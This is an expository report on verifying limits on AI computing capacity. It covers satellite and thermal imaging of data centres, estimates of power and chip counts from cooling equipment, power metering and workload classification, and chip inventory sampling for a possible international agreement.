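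### Announcements and permits compared with images

Khazna Data Centers announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, on a 100 MW data centre with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day showed the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground, so the Federation of American Scientists judged the announcement accurate. A sharper image a month later showed that the dark line was the beginning of a road.

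On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, with large stretches of bare ground at the eastern end. That image makes the claim very unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because the company had 18 more days to build. Later images are stronger evidence against the claim. In late May and June, workers were still covering a dark base layer with what were probably concrete slabs. On 22 August a framework of thin metal supports was nearing completion, and part of the eastern end was still uncovered. If those supports are the steel structures, the announcement was at least four months early.

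The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". An agreement that tied obligations to a stage of construction would therefore have to define that stage by something visible from above, such as a closed roof. Khazna first promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave a date of December 2026 for the initial phase. The later date is more consistent with both the images and the usual construction time of 18 to 30 months.

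Khazna appears to have overstated its progress, whereas a host evading a limit would build more than it declared. The Federation's other case, the Colossus data centre of Elon Musk's xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, is closer to this. By the Federation's account, officials offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024, but by April 2025 photographs showed 35 at the site. These were taken from an aeroplane on a specially commissioned flight, not by a satellite. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October showed 12.

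Individual turbines were recognisable in the October image, which supports the Federation's view that a satellite could also have found the excess. Someone would still have had to order a sharp image at the right time, and recent ones cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. The images also did not show where the dismantled turbines went, which would matter to a verifier concerned that the host was equipping a second site.

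The Federation also estimated power at Memphis from the size of equipment. The local utility had published a satellite picture that labelled a planned substation as 150 MW. A third substation nearby was about the same size, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply 150 MW. The utility had already announced that xAI would receive another 150 MW through a new substation, which agrees with the inference but means that it was not a blind test. The substation used for comparison was actually supplying 142 MW.

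### From cooling units to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre needs enough cooling equipment to remove it. Epoch AI therefore estimates power from the cooling equipment. Its analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure features such as the number and diameter of the fans. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Chillers and cooling towers need different models because towers remove heat by evaporating water.

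The result leads to the site's IT power, which is the capacity of its servers and network equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is slightly more than 1, because power supplies and lighting also produce heat that the cooling has to remove. Total facility power includes the electricity for the cooling itself:

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

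Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. When it lacks better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical ratio of about 1.3.

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m in diameter. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. Epoch AI could check this against a permit, which states a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, every 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

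144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Because the cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210.5 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2.

To get from power to chips, Epoch AI divides by the power that each chip requires along with its share of other equipment:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

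The server overhead covers the processors, memory and network parts that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers equipment outside the AI servers. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses 1.74 for the two overheads combined. If a site has 100 MW of IT power and each of these chips uses 1,000 watts, the formula gives 100,000,000 / (1,000 × 1.74), or about 57,000 chips.

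A chip's power rating depends on its type, which satellite images don't show. If the chips in the example above used 500 watts instead of 1,000, the same building would hold about 115,000 of them. When Epoch AI has no direct information, it infers the type from estimates of which chips the owner had bought, allowing three months between sale and installation. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site operational by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200 chips.

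Finally, Epoch AI converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same peak performance:

H100-equivalents = chip quantity × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The operations are calculations with 8-bit numbers, a format that Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs use. If each of the 57,000 chips is twice as fast as an H100, the site has about 115,000 H100-equivalents.

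When a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI also estimates power from that number, multiplying it by server power per chip and the IT overhead. It trusts this method more than the estimate from cooling equipment, but the data it needs is harder to get. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI gathered six estimates of total facility power per building, from sources including company statements, cooling equipment and chip numbers. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

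### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a site's true capacity is 100 MW, four out of five estimates would fall between about 71 and 140 MW. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the error could be as large as a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI could compare its model's results with another figure, such as an estimate from a chip count, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

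The range of 77% to 118% somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data. Epoch AI could compare its estimates with the true cooling capacity in only two cases. Both estimates were nearly perfect, but two cases cannot establish how the model would perform at a site designed to produce a false estimate.

Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, and its model estimated 1.5 GW. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove heat without evaporating water and generally need far more fan area to remove the same amount. Epoch AI noticed the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but the total might have looked plausible if the misidentified units had been a small part of the site.

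Such a mistake largely cancels if the verifier makes it on both dates, as a power meter's constant error does. But if someone corrects the model between those dates, the site appears to shrink even though it hasn't changed. Epoch AI has revised its models as it learned from errors like this one, so a verifier can't treat the difference between an old and a new database entry as a real change. The verifier has to recalculate the baseline from the original images with the revised model.

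### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, is building a data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an analysis Epoch AI published in November 2026, describes a site in three zones, for which the builders demolished whole villages. Only two of the zones have enough cooling for AI chips, so Epoch AI leaves the third out of its estimate.

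Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the first clearing of land to October 2023. Coloured fringes on Building 1's fans suggested that it was operating by 11 June 2025, with an estimated 42 MW of IT power. Building 4's structure had been complete since February 2025 except for several cooling towers. On 5 March 2026 the towers were in place, but a crane still stood over the building. Vapour was visible above Building 1's towers but not above Building 4's. By 12 May Building 4's fans showed fringes and cars were parked outside, and Epoch AI counted it as operational. It counted Building 5 as operational by 18 August, bringing the total to 170 MW.

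These are the latest possible dates. Building 4 could have started at any time in the 68 days between the March and May images, and part of it might have been running earlier without visible vapour. The completion of the structure was a poor guide to when computing began, because Epoch AI did not judge the building operational until more than a year later.

The estimate also relies on sources other than images. Cottier and Bye put the campus's capacity for AI at up to 286 MW, while the database lists only 216 MW once a fourth building, Building 2, starts operating. The difference matches an adjustment for empty racks. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district, and 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW. Epoch AI forecasts that Building 2 will start operating on 22 December 2026, based on a local government notice about a completion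 filing in September and an allowance of three months for installing servers.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the analysis, reports an estimate of about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B in the three operating buildings, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The chip estimate is based on Huawei's chip sales and allows for the delay before installation. As a check, Epoch AI compared its power estimate of 286 MW with the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). The power estimate lies between the two, but neither capacity is a direct measure of IT power, because a substation also supplies the cooling and backup generators at large AI sites often cover only part of the load.

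According to Cottier and Bye, Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. If both power estimates have the usual uncertainty and Epoch AI has the chip types right, the true share is very probably between 3% and 15%. Images can therefore show whether one site is far larger than another, even when the size of each is uncertain.

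### The smallest detectable change in capacity

To work out the minimum detectable change, suppose the errors in two estimates of the same site are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio between estimate and truth follows a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. If 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

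σ = ln 1.4 / 1.28 ≈ 0.26

If the errors on the two dates are independent, the difference between the logarithms has a standard deviation of 0.26 × √2, or about 0.37. At 95% confidence, the verifier can rule out error as the explanation only if the ratio between the estimates exceeds

exp(1.96 × 0.37) ≈ 2.1

If the first estimate were 100 MW, the second would have to be above about 210 MW or below about 48 MW to show a change. The verifier would still miss a real 2.1-fold growth in capacity about half the time, because errors would push the measured ratio below the threshold. To limit missed changes to 5% as well, the real change would have to be about 3.8-fold.

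The errors in two estimates of the same site are often not independent, so the method may be more useful for enforcing a limit than these figures suggest. At Omaha, the main uncertainty is how much heat one tower can remove. If the verifier counts seven towers in one image and eight identical ones in the next, that uncertainty affects both estimates equally and cancels in their ratio. Cooling capacity has grown by one-seventh, or 14%, whatever the capacity of a single tower. The size of the addition in megawatts is less certain. The model's estimate is 30 MW, and an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would make it 21 or 42 MW.

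The errors cancel only if both images are sharp enough to show every unit and aligned well enough for the verifier to match each old unit across them. The units must also be of the same type and run under similar conditions. A site that adds towers to an existing row usually meets these requirements.

The errors in two estimates are closer to independent if the host replaces its cooling system between them, for instance by removing evaporative towers and installing chillers, because the later estimate then uses a different model with different errors. The same is true if the baseline comes from a permit and the later estimate from images, or if the verifier compares two sites, as with Horinger and Colossus 2.

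Many real cases fall in between. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the threshold falls from 2.1-fold to about 1.26-fold. An expansion with a new kind of cooling is even easier to detect, because the new equipment stands on previously empty ground. If a host adds a hall with chillers and the hall's estimated capacity is 40 MW, the verifier can be certain that the hall is new but can only place its capacity at around 29 to 56 MW. The verifier should therefore compare the images unit by unit before comparing totals. At Horinger, the estimated growth from 42 to 170 MW in 14 months exceeds even the 3.8-fold threshold, but the two additional operating buildings would have been enough evidence on their own.

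An additional cooling tower doesn't prove that the host has added chips, because it may be a spare or a response to hotter summers. It is worse for a verifier if the host adds chips without any change visible in satellite images. If 24% of the racks at Horinger are empty, Huawei could fill them and increase the site's computing by almost a third (1 / 0.76 ≈ 1.32) without adding a building. If the cooling is already sized for full racks, as Epoch AI's adjustment implies, Huawei wouldn't need a new tower either.

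### The dispute over what images are worth

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their case, it is hard to tell from an image how many chips a data centre holds, what type they are or how much power they consume.

The Federation concedes that images cannot show chips, but defends using them to verify visible construction and roughly estimate capacity. The Ajman images support this defence because they contradicted the company's own account. Epoch AI's method also produces chip numbers, but it takes the chip types from sales estimates or company statements, so it doesn't refute Heim and Pilz on whether images can show chips. It answers them partly on power, since its estimates are usually close to a site's capacity but do not measure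 consumption. The Federation notes that an analyst can count cooling towers but can't tell how fast the fans are turning, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to establish whether a site is operating.

Chip replacement is the most serious gap in satellite monitoring of an agreement that limits computing. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. If a host replaced Huawei chips with them at a 170 MW site, its computing would rise from 81,000 to about 200,000 H100-equivalents with no change in power or cooling. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects a similar divergence at a real site, where IT power grows from 237 to 395 MW, a factor of 1.7, between September 2026 and the third quarter of 2028, while computing grows 4.5-fold. A verifier who inferred the growth in computing from cooling equipment alone would miss most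 of it.

Satellite images seldom show who uses a data centre. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 221 MW of IT power, and names TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, only as the possible owner and user of the chips there. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from cloud providers under arrangements that are often secret. If an agreement restricted particular developers, a change of tenant could violate it even if nothing on the site moved.

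Some large sites lack the features the method depends on. Amazon's standard cloud data centre building has no obvious external fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI considers its cooling model unsuitable for these buildings, but expects the design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. A host that wanted to hide its chips could still accept lower density.

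Small sites are a wider problem because they may occupy ordinary commercial buildings, which is why the Federation limits its claims to data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, 5,000 chips need less than 8 MW, so a site of that size could hold the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues regard as large-scale computing and still look like any other industrial building. Dividing a large project among several such buildings would make it harder to find, but the host would have to connect them.

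Even a large site is hard to find without a hint. The Federation doubts that analysts can reliably pick out unknown data centres from images alone, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch AI has had some success when it knew roughly where to search. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts found freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching for one of Meta's in Ohio. A verifier with a declared list of sites would have less searching to do, but would still have trouble finding any site the host left off the list. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* treats buildings up to about 10 km apart as a single data centre if they share an owner or operator, so images of the declared plot alone may not cover the whole data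 centre.

Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It calculates the share by comparing the computing capacity at known sites with the total implied by chip sales. The share was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and 44% across 86 sites by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This rapid rise suggests that much of the missing capacity was at sites Epoch AI had not yet examined, rather than at sites that satellites cannot show. The 90% interval still leaves between 21% and 70% of the world's capacity outside the database, so a site's absence from it is weak evidence that the site does not exist.

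## Changes in heat and electricity use

Changes inside a building, such as filling empty racks or giving the chips different work, alter how much electricity the site uses and how much heat it gives off, even if the building's outline stays the same. A verifier can look from above for the heat or measure the electricity entering the site.

### From infrared radiation to temperature

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more. A satellite's thermal sensor records the radiation from each patch of ground as a raw number. *A Framework for Automated Multi-Source Satellite Data Analytics and LLM-Based Report Generation* (2026) lists the usual steps for turning that number into a temperature. Software first converts the number to radiance, a physical measure of the radiation that reached the satellite. It then calculates the brightness temperature, which is how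 warm a perfect emitter would have to be to give off that much radiation. Finally, it estimates the surface temperature by correcting for the atmosphere and for how well the surface emits radiation.

The sensor measures the temperature of the surfaces in view, not of the air, a distinction that *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) makes for cities. At a data centre, it measures the roof and the tops of the cooling units but not the warm air from the fans. The roof may be well insulated, so the cooling units are usually more informative.

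A roof's material affects how warm it looks in a thermal image, because surfaces at the same temperature emit different amounts of infrared. If a new coating lowers a roof's emissivity (its emission as a share of a perfect emitter's at the same temperature) from 0.95 to 0.90, a roof at 27 °C can look almost 4 °C cooler although its temperature has not changed. Bare metal emits far less and reflects the cold sky, so it looks much colder than it is. During the day, a dark roof absorbs more sunlight than a white one and gets hotter.

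As with optical images, the verifier should compare thermal images from the same season and hour, preferably taken at night and in similar wind. A nearby building with the same kind of roof can serve as a reference. Suppose the cooling units measure 12 °C in the baseline and 24 °C later, while the roof of a neighbouring warehouse goes from 10 °C to 14 °C. The units have warmed by 12 °C, but 4 °C of that is probably due to the weather, leaving 8 °C to explain.

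Cloud can't be corrected for in this way. Its droplets and ice crystals absorb the radiation from below and emit their own, so the satellite measures the temperature of the cloud top. *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026) reports that cloud covers about 67% of the Earth's surface at any time. Thin cloud is more likely to mislead, because it lowers the reading slightly while the pixel can still look usable. Smoke is less of a problem, and *Wildfire Propagation Modeling using Satellite-Derived Parameters and Generalized Elliptical Frames* (2025) describes thermal sensors as dependable for finding fires through dense smoke.

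### Public and commercial thermal images

Suppose a row of cooling units covers 1,000 m² and is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings. MODIS, an instrument on a NASA satellite, passes over by day and by night, but its thermal pixels are 1 km wide. The row would fill a thousandth of a pixel and raise its average temperature by 0.01 °C, which is far too little to detect. Landsat 9's thermal pixels are about 100 m wide (suppliers resample them to 30 m), so the row would warm one of them by about 1 °C. That might be detectable on a large site, but Landsat 9 images a site every 16 days, according to *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025), and cloud spoils many of the images.

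SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images with 3.5 m pixels. The same row of cooling units would cover about 80 of these, enough to distinguish working units from idle ones. SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that it can detect when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. Its example is a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the image distinguishes active from dormant parts of the site, but attributes this to SatVu. Neither account compares the image with metered power or gives an error rate.

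SatVu also claims that its monitoring works "regardless of weather", but thermal infrared does not pass through thick cloud. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), the company's HotSat-2 satellite records wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometres, whereas measuring the absolute temperature of the sea requires a pair of channels near 11 and 12 micrometres to correct for water vapour. The sensors with that pair have much coarser pixels. HotSat-2 is therefore better at showing which of two neighbouring cooling units is warmer than at measuring exact temperatures on two dates.

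Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because heat is hard to mask, but they note that operators could evade detection by pumping the heat into a large body of water. The study of underwater data centres supports that concern. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 MW for up to 100 km, but the plant releases it at the surface. A data centre of 150 to 200 MW that released its heat at depth would leave no comparable trace.

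### Metering from the substation to the rack

A thermal image shows roughly where a site is active at one moment, while an electricity meter records power use continuously and much more precisely. A meter at the substation covers the whole site, so it can detect a change but not locate it. Meters on each building narrow the location to a hall, and meters on each rack narrow it to a few dozen chips.

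The closer the measurements are to the chips, the more the verifier also learns about the host's business. A monthly total for the site reveals little beyond what the electricity supplier already knows. Readings for each hall can show which projects are growing, and rapid readings for each rack can show when an experiment starts, fails or resumes. A probe on a single chip's power cable is the most intrusive option. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expect such probes would need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

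A substation meter is only useful if it covers every source of the data centre's power. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee draws power from its own gas plant about 1.5 km away, across the border in Mississippi. The study measured the plant's exhaust with TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that covers the area hourly in pixels of 2 by 4.5 km. A verifier can use exhaust as a rough, independent sign that a private plant is running, but can't tell from it where the electricity goes.

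### What a metering error means in chips

Suppose a site draws 100 MW and the random error of its meter has a standard deviation of 0.5%, or 0.5 MW. The 0.5% is an illustrative value from Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, and not a measured one. For the power per chip, Colossus 2 offers a guide, with roughly 770,000 GPUs and a demand of nearly 1 GW in July 2026. That is about 1.3 kW per chip, including its share of other equipment. One standard deviation of error then corresponds to

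0.5 MW / 1.3 kW ≈ 385 chips

With a 5% rate of false alarms and a 5% rate of missed changes, the smallest detectable change between two such readings is about 2.3 MW, or 1,800 chips. If the same relative error applies to smaller units, the smallest detectable change is about 450 chips for a 25 MW hall and two chips for a rack of 64. But the site has about 1,200 such racks, so a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 60 false alarms at every comparison. Rack meters therefore need a stricter alarm threshold, which raises the smallest change they can detect.

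The assumed power per chip also adds uncertainty. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips peaked at 8.4 kW, although the manufacturer rates them at 10.2 kW. If such servers used the whole 100 MW, there would be about 78,000 chips at the rated power or 95,000 at the measured peak.

Ordinary swings in load are often larger than the metering error. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Power falls by about 30% during each pause, according to the published measurements that Kimpson and colleagues used in their simulations. If one training run occupied the whole site, power would swing by 30 MW, as much as 23,000 chips use. Averaging the readings over several minutes removes this swing, but slower ones remain. Temperature changes the speed of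 training by 1 to 2% over a day, and if power changes in proportion, the effect is as large as adding or removing 770 to 1,500 chips.

A change in workload matters more. The study of power profiles also cites measurements in which training peaked at about 3% below the rated power and inference at about 21% below it. At a site rated at 100 MW, switching from training to inference would lower the peak by about 18 MW, as much as removing 14,000 chips. Without a common test, total power is therefore a poor substitute for counting chips. The verifier could reduce this problem by having the host run the same test program on every chip at both readings, but this would interrupt the host's work.

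### Telling training from inference and idling

How power use varies over time can reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that classifying work this way would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state. In experiments in 2026, classification was highly accurate when nobody disguised the work, but results were mixed when someone did.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 other activities, including idling. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55%. Training stood out because the current dips briefly while the chip updates the weights. Idling counted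 as non-AI work, so the 97% does not measure how well the method separates an idle chip from one running other non-AI work, such as a sorting program. The inference traces covered only processing prompts, not generating answers.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine signals read once a second from the chips themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop card to the B200, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they trained the classifier on one data-centre chip model and tested it on another, but often fell below 50% when they trained it on consumer cards and tested it on data-centre chips. The method relies on software the host controls,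 so it needs protected hardware to stop the host from falsifying the readings.

Both teams then disguised training as other work. For the hardest disguise, detection fell to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. An extra check for the dip in current raised Gargiulo and Kulp's figures to at least 98%. Their disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

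Kimpson and colleagues studied the harder case of a single meter for a whole facility. Their method detects the rhythm of calculation and pauses and tracks it as its speed changes. In simulations, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so a billing meter that reports every 15 minutes would be useless.

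The strongest disguise, which varies the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method caught 87% of such runs. In a small experiment, the disguise required 93% more computation to train an equally good model. These results are less certain than those from real chips, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large facility and designed the simulated inference themselves. Other work with a regular rhythm, such as processing prompts in large batches, could cause false alarms. A host could also use batteries to smooth out the rhythm in its power use, in which case the verifier would need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

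### A baseline of declared work

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier records the chip's supply current while it does only declared work, and a program trained on those recordings raises an alarm if the current later stops resembling them. On one H200, the method detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. The half hour of inference is too short to rule out several false alarms an hour.

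The baseline is the weak point. When Kimpson took one from about four minutes of a single session, the program flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so a verifier should record over several days. Deliberate tampering with the baseline is worse because no false alarms reveal it. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the hardest-to-detect form of disguised training undetectable. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and then run known training to check that the alarm still works. Ordinary training is too easy a test, since the detector still flagged almost all of it after the tampering.

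An alarm from this method means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared non-AI work kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time and scored no differently from hidden training. All the AI work in the experiment used one small model with 168 million parameters, so a busy site with many models would need a far larger baseline.

### Why energy does not convert simply to computation

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier could estimate the number of operations from a site's energy use, though perhaps only accurately enough to expose large violations. A mixture of old and new chips makes this harder, because newer chips can perform more operations with the same energy. An Nvidia A100 from 2020 is rated at 400 W and can perform up to 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while the newer H100 is rated at 700 W and can perform up to 1,979 trillion.

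Suppose a hall contains 10,000 A100s and 10,000 H100s, and the meter shows 4 MW after the verifier subtracts idle power. All the A100s could be running at full speed, which gives 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 5,700 H100s could be, which gives 11.3 × 10¹⁸, 80% more. Even with a perfect inventory of the hall, the verifier can't tell which chips are running, because it has one measurement and two unknowns. Separate meters for the A100 and H100 racks would show how much power each type is using.

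The energy used per operation varies even on a single chip. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100, a 25-fold range. Most of the variation came from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic uses far more energy than 8-bit arithmetic. The values being multiplied changed energy use by almost a further factor of two. Idle power also varied, from 63 to 96 W, depending on what the chip had just been doing.

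A host can exploit this range by using less energy for its declared work and spending the rest on hidden work. If the host declares 16-bit work, which used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, the verifier has to accept the higher figure as honest. Each declared operation can therefore free up to 1.09 picojoules, enough for two hidden 8-bit operations, which use as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

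The hidden work also has to fit into the chip's spare time. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit, the host could use the remaining 58% of the time for hidden operations equal to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. This upper limit assumes that the host achieves every saving at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. They could lower the upper limit to 5.9% only with much more access, including the ability to re-run the declared work at an observed clock speed and voltage.

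## Keeping track of a stock of chips

Electricity use depends on what the chips are doing as well as on how many there are, so a verifier who needs to know the number has to count them. Chips also arrive and leave between counts. An inventory balance takes account of this:

opening stock + receipts − removals = expected closing stock

Suppose a site held 10,000 chips on 1 January. By 30 June its records show 1,200 chips received and 700 removed, of which 500 went to another declared site and 200 to a recycler. The site should now hold 10,500 chips, but inspectors find 10,436. The other 64 may have left without a record, a clerk may have entered a delivery twice, or the inspectors may have skipped a rack. Inspectors could check for a skipped rack by recounting, and for a duplicate entry by comparing the records with the supplier's invoices. A surplus of 64 would also need explaining, because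 it would mean that chips had arrived from a source missing from the records.

The records can balance and still be false, because the host supplies the figures for receipts and removals. If the 200 chips recorded as recycled went to a secret site, the June count would still match the records. Each entry therefore needs confirmation from someone else. Inspectors can check deliveries against the manufacturer's shipping list and transfers against the receiving site's inventory, and they can watch the recycler destroy the chips.

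A correct total can also hide a substitution. If the host replaces 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips with 64 older A100s, the total stays the same, but at the chips' rated speeds the site loses the equivalent of about 44 H100s. Counting each model separately would reveal this swap, but not the replacement of 64 working H100s with 64 broken ones. To detect that, the verifier has to compare serial numbers. Every serial number on the January list should reappear on the June list or among the removals, and every serial number on the June list should appear on the January list or in the receipts. After a swap of 64 chips, 64 serial numbers fail each test.

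### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip to find a large discrepancy. Suppose the host's list contains N chips, of which D are missing or substituted, and the verifier picks n entries at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all n are in order is

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

If 2 of 10 chips are missing and an inspector checks 3 at random, the chance that all 3 are present is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore about 53%.

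A simpler formula comes from considering each missing chip separately. Its chance of escaping the sample is 1 − n/N, so the chance that all D escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to b, the chance of missing all of them that the verifier is willing to accept, gives

n = N(1 − b^(1/D))

The approximation slightly overstates the risk (49% instead of 47% in the small example), so the sample it gives is large enough. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing and b = 5%, n is about 300. The table shows the sample size needed from 100,000 chips for other numbers of missing or substituted chips.

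| Missing or substituted chips | Sample for a 5% chance of missing all | Sample for a 1% chance of missing all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25,887 | 36,905 |
| 100 | 2,952 | 4,501 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 460 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 93 |

The required sample size depends mainly on the share of chips missing, not on the size of the stock. If 100 chips are missing from a stock of 10,000, again 1%, the verifier still has to check about 300 to have a good chance of detecting the loss. Finding all 300 sampled chips present gives good evidence that less than 1% of the stock is missing, but little evidence about whether a single rack is missing.

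The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its nuclear inspections with the same approximation. It derives D from the amount of material that matters, which for plutonium is 8 kg. If each container holds half a kilogram, a state would have to divert 16 containers, so D is 16. An AI agreement would need a comparable figure for chips. If it adopted the threshold for large-scale computing used by Baker and colleagues, D would be in the thousands and the samples would be small. But the verifier would have to draw its samples from the host's whole stock, because a host with 100 sites could collect 5,000 chips by taking only 50 from each.

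### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the verifier chooses at random from a list the host can no longer change. If the host knew the selection in advance, it could make sure that those 300 chips were in place. Sampling from the list only tests whether the listed chips exist. To find unlisted chips, inspectors have to choose positions on the floor at random and check that the chips there appear on the list.

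The chips must also stay where they are during the count. Suppose two halls should hold 5,000 chips each but the second holds only 4,000. If inspectors count the first hall on Monday and the second on Tuesday, the host can move 1,000 chips overnight and pass both counts. Inspectors can prevent this by counting both halls at the same time or by sealing the first hall as soon as they have counted it.

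Inspectors also have to identify chips reliably. If they recognise a substituted chip only 80% of the time, they need about 374 checks instead of 300. Checking more chips doesn't help against a substitute that passes every time. Misread serial numbers cause false alarms. If inspectors misread one in 200, a sample of 300 from an honest host has a 78% chance of producing at least one mismatch, so they should reread any number that doesn't match before reporting it.

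Checking whole racks instead of single chips saves the verifier almost no work. At 64 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill 1,563 racks, and a host that removes 1,000 chips may take them all from just 16. With 16 bad racks among 1,563, the verifier must open 267 racks, by the formula. A sample of 300 chips chosen singly would be spread over about 270 racks.

### What identifies a chip

A serial number printed on a chip's casing is easy to read but easy to copy. A cryptographic key inside the chip is harder to fake. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate containing the matching public key. To check the chip's identity, the verifier sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the verifier uses the public key to confirm the signature. Because the number is new each time, the host can't replay an old answer.

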